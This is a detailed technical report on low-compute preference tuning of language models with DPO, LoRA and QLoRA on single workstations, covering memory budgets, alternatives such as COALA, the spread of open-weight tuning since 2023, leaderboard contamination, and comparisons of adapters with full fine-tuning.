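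To compress a matrix, software splits it into blocks of 64 weights, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and replaces the result with the nearest of the 16 values. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.375, and the nearest value is 0.338. Multiplying by 0.08 to restore the scale gives 0.027, which is 10% less than the original weight. Training adjusts the adapter with these errors already in place, so the adapter can compensate for some of them.

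Each block also needs its own scale, the number the software divided by. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or 0.5 GB for 8 billion weights. Double quantization compresses the scales to 8 bits each and adds one 32-bit constant for every 256 blocks. This lowers the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and the total to 4.127, which saves about 0.4 GB on the 8-billion-weight model.

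Paged optimizer states protect a run against brief peaks in memory use. If a batch with unusually long texts fills the card, the driver moves Adam's running averages to the computer's main memory and brings them back for the next update. With a small adapter, these averages occupy only a few hundred megabytes, so paging can free enough memory for a run that is slightly over the card's limit but not for one that is far over it.

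Before each multiplication, software converts the compressed weights back to 16-bit numbers. It looks up the value for every weight, multiplies it by the block's scale and writes the result to a temporary matrix, which it discards afterwards. The backward run repeats the conversion. QLoRA therefore needs a little more computation than LoRA but uses about a quarter of the memory for the frozen matrices.

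### Getting the reference model from the same weights

Training software recovers DPO's reference model by skipping the term $BA$, which switches the adapter off. It runs each pair twice, once with the adapter and once without, and gets both sets of probabilities from one copy of the weights. Under QLoRA both runs use the same compressed weights, so the reference has the same rounding errors. The run without the adapter needs no backward pass, but it adds time to every epoch unless the software has computed the reference scores in advance.

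This works only if the frozen weights are the intended reference. A common mistake is to run supervised fine-tuning with an adapter and then continue training the same adapter with DPO. Switching the adapter off then restores the model from before supervised fine-tuning, so the drift penalty pulls training towards a model that may not follow instructions at all. One fix is to merge the first adapter into the weights before DPO starts. Another is to keep a frozen copy of the adapter, which takes about 88 MB, and switch to that copy for the reference run.

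### A memory budget for DPO on 8 billion weights

The table shows the memory needed for DPO with QLoRA on Llama 3.1 8B at rank 16. The calculation assumes checkpointing and one preference pair at a time, with 1,024 tokens each for the prompt plus preferred answer and the prompt plus rejected answer.

| Item | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen matrices, 4-bit | 7.0 billion × 4.127 bits | 3.6 GB |
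| Embedding and output layers, 16-bit | 1.05 billion × 2 bytes | 2.1 GB |
| Adapter, gradients and optimizer | 44 million × 16 bytes | 0.7 GB |
| Activations | 2,048 tokens, 32 layers | 0.9 GB |
| Output scores | 2,048 × 128,256 × 3 copies × 4 bytes | 3.2 GB |
| Total | | 10.5 GB |

The embedding layer turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer turns the model's final results into a score for every token in the vocabulary. QLoRA software usually leaves both at 16 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the two layers contain 13% of the weights but take up more than a third of the frozen model's memory.

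Without checkpointing, the activations would take about 11 GB, because the card would have to keep roughly 84,000 numbers per token in each of the 32 layers. LoRA hardly reduces this. The gradient of each thin matrix depends on that matrix's input, so the card has to keep the inputs even though $W$ is frozen. Checkpointing keeps only the 4,096 numbers per token that enter each layer and recomputes the rest one layer at a time.

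The memory used by the output scores is easy to overlook. The model produces 128,256 scores at every position, and a simple implementation stores the scores, the log-probabilities and the gradients at 32 bits each. If the card processed four pairs together, the total would rise to 22.5 GB, and the scores would account for more than half of it. Gradient accumulation avoids this by processing one pair at a time and adding up the gradients before updating the adapter.

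The driver and temporary matrices typically add about another gigabyte, so the job should fit comfortably on a 16 GB card and only just on a 12 GB one. With the frozen model stored at 16 bits, the same calculation gives about 21 GB, which requires a 24 GB card.

### What better kernels save

A kernel is a program that runs on the graphics card. Ordinary software calls one kernel after another and writes each intermediate result to memory. A fused kernel combines several steps, so it can compute the output scores for a small slice of the text, extract the log-probabilities and gradients it needs, and discard the scores before moving to the next slice. This eliminates most of the 3.2 GB in the table, and the result is the same up to rounding.

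In *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model using DPO with LoRA, and applied the output layer only to the answer tokens, skipping the prompt and padding. This cut peak memory from 23.6 to 14.7 GB per card and left the rewards identical. Scoring a random 60% of the answer tokens saved only another 0.6 GB.

The open-source project Unsloth publishes kernels and settings of this kind for consumer cards. In its *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide*, Unsloth reports that, by its own measurement, it trained Inkling 2 Mini, a 26.4-billion-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, within 21.1 GB on a 24 GB card. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains 128 small networks, or experts. Only a few of them process each token, but all of them have to be in memory. The fused kernel for the output scores saved 2.29 GB,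 and additional checkpointing saved about 1 GB.

Storing the experts in 4 bits saved much more. Unsloth reports a memory peak of 29.4 GiB on an A100, compared with 58.3 GiB for Hugging Face's standard training library (a GiB is 7% more than a GB). But the standard software could not compress this model's experts, so it loaded a 47.8 GiB model instead of a 14.5 GiB one. That 33.3 GiB difference is larger than the gap between the two peaks, so the comparison is little evidence of the kernels' effect on memory. The runs also used supervised fine-tuning, whereas DPO would have to process two answers per example and add a reference run.

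The guide also shows that compressing some weights damages the model. Inkling 2 Mini runs 12 of its layers three times for each token, and small gates control what passes from one round to the next. When the standard software compressed the gates along with everything else, training began with a loss of 3.4 to 3.9 instead of 0.4 to 1.2. Leaving the gates at 16 bits fixed the problem.

### Skipping half of the backward run

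In work from October 2026, Wu and colleagues also tried to shorten DPO training, using a method called branch pruning. For each pair, it picks either the preferred or the rejected answer at random and computes only that answer's part of the gradient. The other answer still needs a forward pass, because the loss depends on the margin between the two, but no backward pass. The method doubles the part it computes, so the gradient is correct on average, though noisier.

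The experiments used a version of DPO that averages the log-ratios over the tokens instead of summing them. On eight accelerators with 32 GB each, branch pruning cut the training time of the Qwen model from 188 to 128 minutes. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 58.33% to 58.08%. A second run with a different random seed lost 0.45 points, and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model lost 0.31 points while its training time fell from 211 to 142 minutes. The drops in accuracy are small and based on three pairs of runs, but they appeared in all three. Scores on open-ended questions were mixed.

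Each accelerator used at most 19 GB of memory during the ordinary Qwen run, so the run could also fit on a 24 GB card. A single card as fast as one of the accelerators would take about 25 hours to complete the full run, and branch pruning would save about eight of those hours. Two other shortcuts are harder to justify because both lowered average accuracy. Cutting answers short at random saved 8% to 11% of memory but at most 2.1% of the time per step, and scoring only some of the tokens saved little memory or time.

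### COALA: training a classifier and leaving the model alone

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, ICML 2026) presents COALA, a method that avoids training the language model. COALA runs the answers in a preference dataset through the frozen model and saves the model's last internal results, a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. It then trains a small two-layer network to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using those numbers.

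Feng and Pilanci train this network in a form that makes the problem convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. Each unit in the first layer is either on or off for a given example. Fixing a sample of these on-off patterns in advance makes the output linear in the remaining weights, so a standard solver can find the best weights with little tuning. A second stage refits only the last layer with a preference loss similar to DPO's.

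The classifier affects the text only during generation. The frozen model produces likely next tokens, and every five tokens the classifier scores the possible continuations and shifts their probabilities. This makes COALA closer to guided generation than to DPO. Users have to run the classifier alongside the model for every answer, and scoring several continuations takes extra computation that is not included in the training compute.

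In the published comparison, COALA ran on an RTX 4090 gaming card with 24 GB of memory, while DPO ran on an A100 with 40 GB. For the Llama model, Feng and Pilanci report 1,805 trillion operations for COALA, or 17.6% of the 10,253 trillion they report for DPO. These figures can hardly be totals for the full training runs, because an 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 billion operations to process one token. At that rate, 1,805 trillion operations would cover about 113,000 tokens, or about two for each of the 59,045 training pairs. The hardware comparison also makes DPO look more demanding than it has to be, because the DPO runs used LoRA at 16-bit precision. With a 4-bit model, DPO should fit on the same RTX 4090.

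COALA matched or beat DPO on the Llama model. Its adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 40.9% to DPO's 40.7% after training on tutoring conversations, and 20.6% to 18.9% after training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Feng and Pilanci averaged each score over only twenty questions per judge, so a win rate of 40% has a sampling error of about 11 points. They also asked 107 people to choose among the outputs of four methods. On educational questions, people chose COALA 39.1% of the time and DPO 28.8%, with overlapping error margins. COALA's lead was clearer on film reviews, at 42.7% to 24.8%.

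The method depends on what the frozen model's internal results already contain. For Llama, the first-stage classifier identified the preferred answer 90% of the time on film reviews, where it only had to detect positive or negative sentiment, and 71% of the time on the tutoring data. On UltraFeedback it was right 57.7% of the time, not far above guessing. Feng and Pilanci expect COALA to fall behind full fine-tuning on tasks that need finer distinctions or a fundamentally different way of writing. For a narrow task with clear preferences, it may still be an alternative that needs less compute.

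### Desktops with shared memory

A user can also buy a machine with more memory instead of reducing the amount that training needs. NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share 128 GB of memory. This is four times as much as an RTX 5090 has, but it is several times slower to read and write.

NVIDIA's *使用 PyTorch 进行微调*, a Chinese-language guide to fine-tuning on the machine, includes scripts for full fine-tuning of a 4-billion-weight model, LoRA on 7 billion weights and QLoRA on 72 billion. These sizes are consistent with the memory count. Full fine-tuning of 4 billion weights takes 64 GB, while 8 billion would fill all 128 GB and leave no room for activations. A 72-billion-weight model takes about 37 GB at 4 bits but 144 GB at 16 bits, and the guide's 16-bit LoRA setup for that size uses two connected machines. The guide also warns that programs may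 run out of memory before reaching the nominal limit because much software does not yet handle shared memory well.

The speed is harder to establish. NVIDIA reports a peak of 53,658 tokens per second for LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. At four operations per weight and token, that would take 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, more than the one quadrillion NVIDIA advertises for the machine's fastest 4-bit arithmetic, so the figure probably does not count tokens in the ordinary sense. A user who followed NVIDIA's instructions reported about 9,000 tokens per second in the company's developer forum thread *DGX Spark PyTorch LLM training throughput up to 8x slower than expected*, and an NVIDIA employee passed the report on to the engineers. Another user tested the machine for six days and calls NVIDIA's numbers "technically accurate" in the notes *dgx lab benchmarks vs reality day 4*, but also describes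 precision problems and memory faults that required hard reboots.

In the *NVIDIA DGX Spark Case Study* (2026), the technology analysts Signal65 trained an adapter on a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion weights for each token. Training ran at about 425 tokens per second and finished 500 steps, or roughly 1.1 million tokens, in 45 minutes. At that speed, one pass over 60,000 preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 39 hours, plus the time for DPO's reference run. Unsloth's step times for Inkling 2 Mini, a model of similar size, imply up to 1,400 tokens per second on an RTX PRO 6000, a much more expensive workstation card, though the models and software differ.

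LMSYS (2025), a research group that develops software for running language models, reached a similar view of the machine after testing it on text generation. It could load models with 70 and 120 billion weights, but the group recommended it for prototypes and experiments at that size and found that it worked best with smaller models. For preference tuning, the main reason to choose such a desktop over a gaming card is to train a model that does not fit on the card. An 8-billion-weight model does fit with QLoRA, and for a model of that size the card's faster memory matters more than the desktop's larger capacity.

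## How did single-workstation tuning spread, and why so quickly?

At the start of 2023, hardly anyone outside a large company had a strong language model to tune. By the end of the year, anyone with a gaming graphics card could download a good base model, a public set of preference pairs and free software to train the model on them. In June 2026, the Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing model weights, listed 134,553 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 70% of them were adapters.

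### From LLaMA to Zephyr

| Date (2023) | Release | Training | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | LLaMA | pretraining only | Meta's data centres |
| March | Alpaca | full supervised fine-tuning | eight 80 GB A100s, 3 hours |
| March | Alpaca-LoRA | supervised fine-tuning of an adapter | one RTX 4090, a few hours |
| May | Guanaco | supervised fine-tuning with QLoRA | one 48 GB card, 24 hours |
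| October | Zephyr | full supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | sixteen 80 GB A100s, 2 to 4 hours |
| November | Zephyr's published recipe | the same two stages, with an adapter option | one card with the adapter option |

LLaMA was a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta gave them to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence, but copies were circulating freely within about a week. The models were good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. In a blog post that March, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison called the lack of instruction tuning their biggest weakness.

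A group at Stanford had a remedy less than three weeks after LLaMA's release. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) took 175 instructions with answers written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more in the same style. Generating these examples cost under $500, and fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them cost less than another $100 in rented computing time. Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

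The tie with text-davinci-003 surprised the team and made Alpaca famous. But it came from 179 comparisons, which leaves a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, such as a wrong capital for Tanzania. They later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

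The eight A100s were cheap to rent for three hours, but an individual was unlikely to own them. Alpaca-LoRA removed the need for them by training an adapter on similar data. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, developed it and that the model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. Running here means generating text with the finished model, not training it.

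Dettmers and colleagues demonstrated QLoRA by training a model, Guanaco, on fewer than 10,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Its largest version reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. In the same paper, the researchers warned that such chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy.

None of these models had learned from preference pairs. DPO appeared within a week of QLoRA, in May 2023, but became widely known in October, when Lewis Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face released Zephyr. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Mistral model on about 200,000 conversations generated with ChatGPT, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The team used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. On MT-Bench,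 a set of 80 two-part questions judged by GPT-4, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had ten times as many weights and was trained on human preferences, scored 6.86. Zephyr still trailed larger models on mathematics and coding.

Zephyr's training needed a small cluster. A four-hour run would cost up to about $270 at the price implied by Alpaca's bill, which was at most about $4 per card per hour. In November, Hugging Face published the code and settings as the Alignment Handbook, together with a version that trains adapters. The published recipe let other people combine the memory saving demonstrated in Guanaco with the loss demonstrated in Zephyr, so preference tuning on a workstation has no single landmark release.

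### What the early claims of parity measured

Alpaca and Guanaco were among several models that seemed to match ChatGPT at a tiny fraction of its cost. Vicuna, another LLaMA model from that spring, was released with the claim that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitation models to test such claims.

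"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, collected from a sharing website, a research corpus and public chat channels. About 70 paid crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, consistent with the earlier claims.

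Benchmarks with right and wrong answers gave a different result. Natural Questions tests short factual answers about people, places and events. Gudibande and colleagues compared the original LLaMA models with versions trained on the broad ChatGPT data and versions trained on about 6,000 questions of the same type as the test:

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
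| Targeted factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad training lowered factual accuracy while raising human ratings. Scores on general knowledge and programming tests did not improve either. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more conversations did not.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the tuned model 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge can see a clear structure and a confident tone at once, but they have to look up the facts. The human test also excluded coding questions, because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, and so missed one of the areas where the models were weak. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers' ratings.

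This corrects the early claims, but low-compute tuning is still useful. The targeted training closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT for the larger model. The imitation models also produced less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation works well for persona, style and following instructions if the base model is already strong. The main purpose of preference tuning is to change how a model behaves, so the finding supports using it for that more than for matching a much stronger model.

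The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, and the paper leaves open whether reinforcement learning with the stronger model's help would do better. But the warning about evaluation applies even more directly to preference tuning, because datasets such as UltraFeedback contain GPT-4's judgements of answers and benchmarks such as MT-Bench also use GPT-4 as the judge. If GPT-4 favours a confident style, that bias affects both the training data and the benchmark scores.

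### Open weights came first

Single-workstation tuning spread after LLaMA and its successors gave people open models that were good enough to be worth tuning. DPO requires access to a model's weights, but access alone did not start the trend. GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019, and Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked much worse on GPT-2 than on LLaMA.

The later history supports this explanation. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and their derivatives, meaning the fine-tuned models and adapters built on them. In January 2024, a few months after Mistral released its first models, European models were the base for 58% of new derivatives. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after it released Llama 3.1. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Developers evidently switched base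 models when a better one appeared, which they could do because the tuning methods work on any of these models.

Model size mattered as well as quality. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights account for 33.8% of downloads in Lambert and Brand's sample, more than any other size class, and models under 10 billion account for about three-quarters. A single gaming card can tune models of these sizes with QLoRA. However, the figures don't show how many people downloaded them for training, because a gaming card can also run these models and automated software tests inflate the download counts of small models.

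Academic papers show a similar dependence on open weights. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Researchers used LLaMA models most often, ahead of OpenAI's GPT models.

### The compute gap

Universities had a strong reason to take up methods that need less compute. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research institute Epoch AI identified none from academia.

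*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed survey of the hardware available to academics. In April 2024, 50 researchers from 35 institutions responded. The typical respondent could use four graphics cards for days at a time, though some waited two or three days for a free card. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Large companies spread a job over several machines to train models that exceed the memory of one server, but 41% of respondents could not do this. One professor at a small American college had only a desktop with four gaming cards.

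The survey lists the three most common cards and their prices. The table shows what four of each could train, based on the memory figures for an 8-billion-weight model from the earlier sections. It assumes that software splits the full training runs evenly over the four cards and that DPO uses precomputed reference scores.

| Four of these cards | Total memory | Price of the cards | Full PPO (288 GB plus activations) | Full DPO (128 GB plus activations) | DPO with QLoRA (about 11 GB) |
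|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 96 GB | $5,200 | no | no | on one card |
| A6000, 48 GB | 192 GB | $19,200 | no | yes | on one card |
| A100, 80 GB | 320 GB | $76,000 | barely | yes | on one card |

The new methods made preference tuning of such a model possible for somebody with four RTX 3090s, and saved time and money for somebody with four A100s. With QLoRA, each of the four cards can also run a separate experiment, which helps when the best settings are unknown.

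The way respondents used their cards also fits the explanation. Between 70% and 80% used them for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones. Only 17% used them for pretraining, always with models under a billion weights. Most said they would run experiments that needed more compute if they had the hardware. But Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth, and PhD students made up about 60% of the sample. People short of hardware may also have been more willing to respond, since the survey was about that shortage.

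Larger and newer studies of published papers have found similar typical numbers of cards. Hao and colleagues found a median of four per accepted paper. Pretraining papers used significantly more cards than papers on tuning or running models, but they made up only 13.3% of the total, compared with 36.1% for work on tuning and adaptation. The true numbers are probably higher than the published ones. Of the 140 papers that had both a published count and an account from the first author, 46% had used more cards than the paper mentioned, often for experiments that it left out, and 15% had used fewer.

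The gap between companies and universities depends on the measure, however. In the same data, companies dominated the top of the range in total computing power, but the number of cards did not differ significantly between academic and industrial papers.

Academic hardware has also improved. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three language-technology conferences. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025. Median computing power rose almost fourteenfold, from 91 to 1,248 trillion operations per second, the equivalent of four A100s. Papers with company authors reported more computing power.

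So researchers took up low-compute tuning while their hardware was getting better, and a growing majority of these papers used more than one or two GPUs. But the hardware didn't keep pace with the models. A researcher with four A100s could train the models of 2020 in full but needed methods that used less compute for those of 2024. This scarcity also existed before 2023 without producing a wave of tuned models, so it can explain the demand for low-compute methods but not when they took off.

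Chen and colleagues also give some reason to think that a group with one workstation could still expect readers for its work. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total reported power but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. However, only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail for these comparisons.

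### Ready-made software and public data

Alpaca depended on work that others had already published. Taori and colleagues credited Meta for the base model, an earlier research project for the method of generating data, and Hugging Face for the training code. Because these already existed, one small team could finish the project in less than two months.

Software then brought the same advantage to non-researchers. TRL, a Hugging Face library for training models on preferences, began in 2020 with PPO and added DPO in the summer of 2023, within about three months of the DPO paper. PEFT, a companion library for adapters, had appeared that February. With both, a user could combine DPO and LoRA in a short script without writing the loss or the adapter code. Three other tools date from 2023: Axolotl, which reduced the script to a settings file; LLaMA-Factory, which added a web interface; and Unsloth,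 which supplied the faster kernels for consumer cards described in the previous section.

The contribution of these tools is hard to measure because they appeared at the same time as the models and methods they supported. The best evidence is how much people now rely on them. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, in which Unsloth's account was the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google. Many of the models on that account are compressed or prepared for fine-tuning, which suggests that users value having this work done for them. Such work received little credit in academic publishing. Only 1.5% of the papers in the study by Hao and colleagues were about tools or infrastructure.

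The case for public preference data is stronger, because collecting such data was expensive. Without it, teams would have had to pay people to rank answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. UltraFeedback was free and had nearly twice as many prompts as InstructGPT's reward model had used. Zephyr came out within a month of both UltraFeedback and the Mistral model it was based on, which would have been impossible if the team had needed to collect its own comparisons. UltraFeedback then became a standard resource. Meng and colleagues used its prompts to compare DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, and COALA used it for training too.

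A shared dataset makes results easier to compare, but models trained on it also share its flaws. Models trained on UltraFeedback learn GPT-4's preferences, including any bias toward style over accuracy. The legal position was also uncertain. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

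### Adapters that people can share

An adapter of under 100 MB uploads in minutes over an ordinary internet connection, and users can try several on one copy of the base model. Adapters were also easier to release in 2023, when LLaMA's licence made it unclear who could distribute modified weights. The Stanford group had to ask Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. An adapter contains none of the original weights, so Wang could publish his separately and leave users to obtain LLaMA themselves.

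The habit of sharing adapters started with image generators. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from the Hugging Face Hub, traces it to the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open model. Thousands of users trained and published LoRA adapters for particular artistic styles. In a sample of the most popular models, image generators' share of downloads rose from 0.3% in the period up to 2022 to 27.9% in 2023. The share for models that used adapters or similar methods rose from 0.7% to 6.1% over the same period, and reached 8.8% in 2025.

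The timing of the image models suggests that they caused much of the jump in 2023, although it also coincides with Alpaca-LoRA and Guanaco. Image models probably also helped language-model tuning indirectly, since users, websites and software were already set up for adapters when LLaMA arrived.

Adapters are not equally popular everywhere. The table shows how many of the derivatives listed in June 2026 were adapters, for six developers of base models:

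| Developer of the base model | Derivatives | Adapters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 70% |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 52% |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 5,974 | 44% |
| Meta (without its older Facebook account) | 38,818 | 13,225 | 34% |
| Black Forest Labs (images) | 38,823 | 37,779 | 97% |
| Stability AI (mainly images) | 12,939 | 10,760 | 83% |

Full fine-tunes outnumber adapters among the derivatives of Meta's models. Some of these fine-tunes may have been trained with LoRA, because a user can merge an adapter into the weights and upload the complete model. The share of adapters therefore only roughly indicates how many people train with adapters.

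### The rise and end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face opened the Open LLM Leaderboard in the spring of 2023. Anybody could submit an open model, and Hugging Face ran it through a fixed set of benchmarks on its own hardware and ranked it by its average score. Hobbyists could get their models tested for free, and within days of finishing a training run they might rank above models from well-known companies.

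Public rankings also reward people for raising the score without improving the model. One way to do this is to train on the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident. UltraFeedback includes about 800 prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and TruthfulQA was part of the leaderboard. Anyone who ran DPO on the original dataset therefore trained on test questions, and the resulting score was a poor measure of truthfulness in general. Other developers later published cleaned versions. Training sets modelled on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, caused a similar problem after Hugging Face added GSM8K to the ranking.

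Model merging made the problem worse. Merging software such as mergekit combines the weights of several fine-tuned models with the same architecture, for example by averaging them. This requires no training and often no graphics card, and it can produce a good model because the fine-tunes may have complementary strengths. But a merged model inherits contamination from the models it combines, and after several rounds of merging it is hard to tell which datasets went into it.

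Merging took little compute, which also encouraged people to make many models and pick the top scorer, even if its lead was luck. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 70% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. If somebody makes 20 equally good merges with independent errors, the top score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. The effect is smaller for merges of the same parents, which tend to make the same mistakes, but people could make as many merges as they liked. By early 2024, merged models held many of the top places among 7-billion-weight models. Hugging Face marked contaminated models and let visitors hide merges.

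These models were less successful outside the leaderboard. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, merged models accounted for 3.8% of downloads among popular models in 2023 and 1.4% in 2024, the year they filled the leaderboard. Part of the 2023 figure probably comes from image models, which users were already merging.

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks with harder ones. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025, saying the tests no longer suited current models and might lead developers to pursue the wrong improvements.

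The leaderboard gave people a reason to publish in 2023 and 2024, but tuning did not depend on it. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the number of models on the Hub nearly doubled over the year to more than 2 million, although the leaderboard was closed for most of that time. The Hub offers other forms of recognition, including a list of trending models, where individual users were the fourth most common source of new models. Interest there also fades quickly, usually peaking right after a model's release and lasting about six weeks.

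### What the 2026 counts can show

The number of Qwen derivatives depends on who counts them and how. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. A count of 134,553 followed in June. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's next report, which Fortune (2026) dates to August 14, as giving a count of 151,448, with users adding about 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of the year. Alibaba told Fortune that there were more than 300,000. These figures all indicate a very large amount of tuning, but none counts preference tuning separately.

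The total number of Qwen adapters doesn't show how many were made by preference tuning. It combines adapters for Qwen's language models with those for its image generators, and plain supervised fine-tuning produces the same kind of adapter file as DPO. TRL adds a label such as "sft" or "dpo" to the page of a model it has trained, but there appears to be no published count of DPO-labelled models. Such a count would miss models whose developers used other software or removed the label.

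The closest substitute is a category in *Economies of Open Intelligence* for models trained with RLHF. Their share of downloads among popular models rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 4.1% in 2025. The category includes chat models that large companies trained in data centres, and a share of downloads doesn't show how many people trained a model on a workstation.

Many uploads also have few or no users. About half of the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but they still attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam. The number of derivatives is better evidence that tuning has become easy than that the results are useful.

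*The 100 Most Popular Hardware Setups for AI Builders* (Hugging Face, 2026) summarised the hardware that 297,135 users had listed on their profiles, so its counts exclude anyone who had not listed a machine. The most common separate graphics card was the RTX 3060, with 4,737 users, and 1,241 users had already listed a DGX Spark. Data-centre and professional hardware made up only 7.7% of the entries in the top 100.

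Hugging Face points out that the 12 GB RTX 3060 has about four times as many users as the faster RTX 3060 Ti, which has 8 GB. This suggests that people choose cards for their memory, although the RTX 3060 was also one of the most common gaming cards. For preference tuning, 12 GB is close to the minimum, so the RTX 3060, the most common card on the list, can just about run the DPO example from the previous section.

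That does not mean its owners do so. Users fill in the list voluntarily, usually name only one machine, and rarely include shared clusters or rented cards. The list is also part of a feature for running models locally, and many of the people on it may never have trained one. RTX 3060 users make up 1.6% of the total, and more than half of all respondents have a setup outside the top 100.

Records of training hardware would be better evidence, but they are often missing. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the model pages, papers and code of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on the Hub. For at least 40%, they found no sign of which chips the developers had used. They found signs of NVIDIA hardware for 1,581 models, but their search terms put gaming cards and A100s in the same category. They also counted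 a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, as strong evidence of NVIDIA hardware, though developers often mention CUDA only to explain how to run a model.

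## Does a low-rank adapter learn as well as full fine-tuning?

A low-rank adapter can match full fine-tuning on typical instruction data if it covers all the model's large matrices, has enough weights for the dataset and trains at a suitable learning rate. It falls behind when the model trains on billions of tokens of new text. Results are mixed for the small ranks that most people use. The main comparisons used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, not DPO.

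### A gap on code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on programming and on mathematics. In each field they tested both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or code and training on questions with answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics). The adapters covered all the large matrices and had ranks of 16, 64 and 256. The team searched for the best learning rate for the adapters and for full fine-tuning separately.

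The table shows the best scores for the largest adapter and for full fine-tuning. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Code questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Raw mathematical text | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Maths questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

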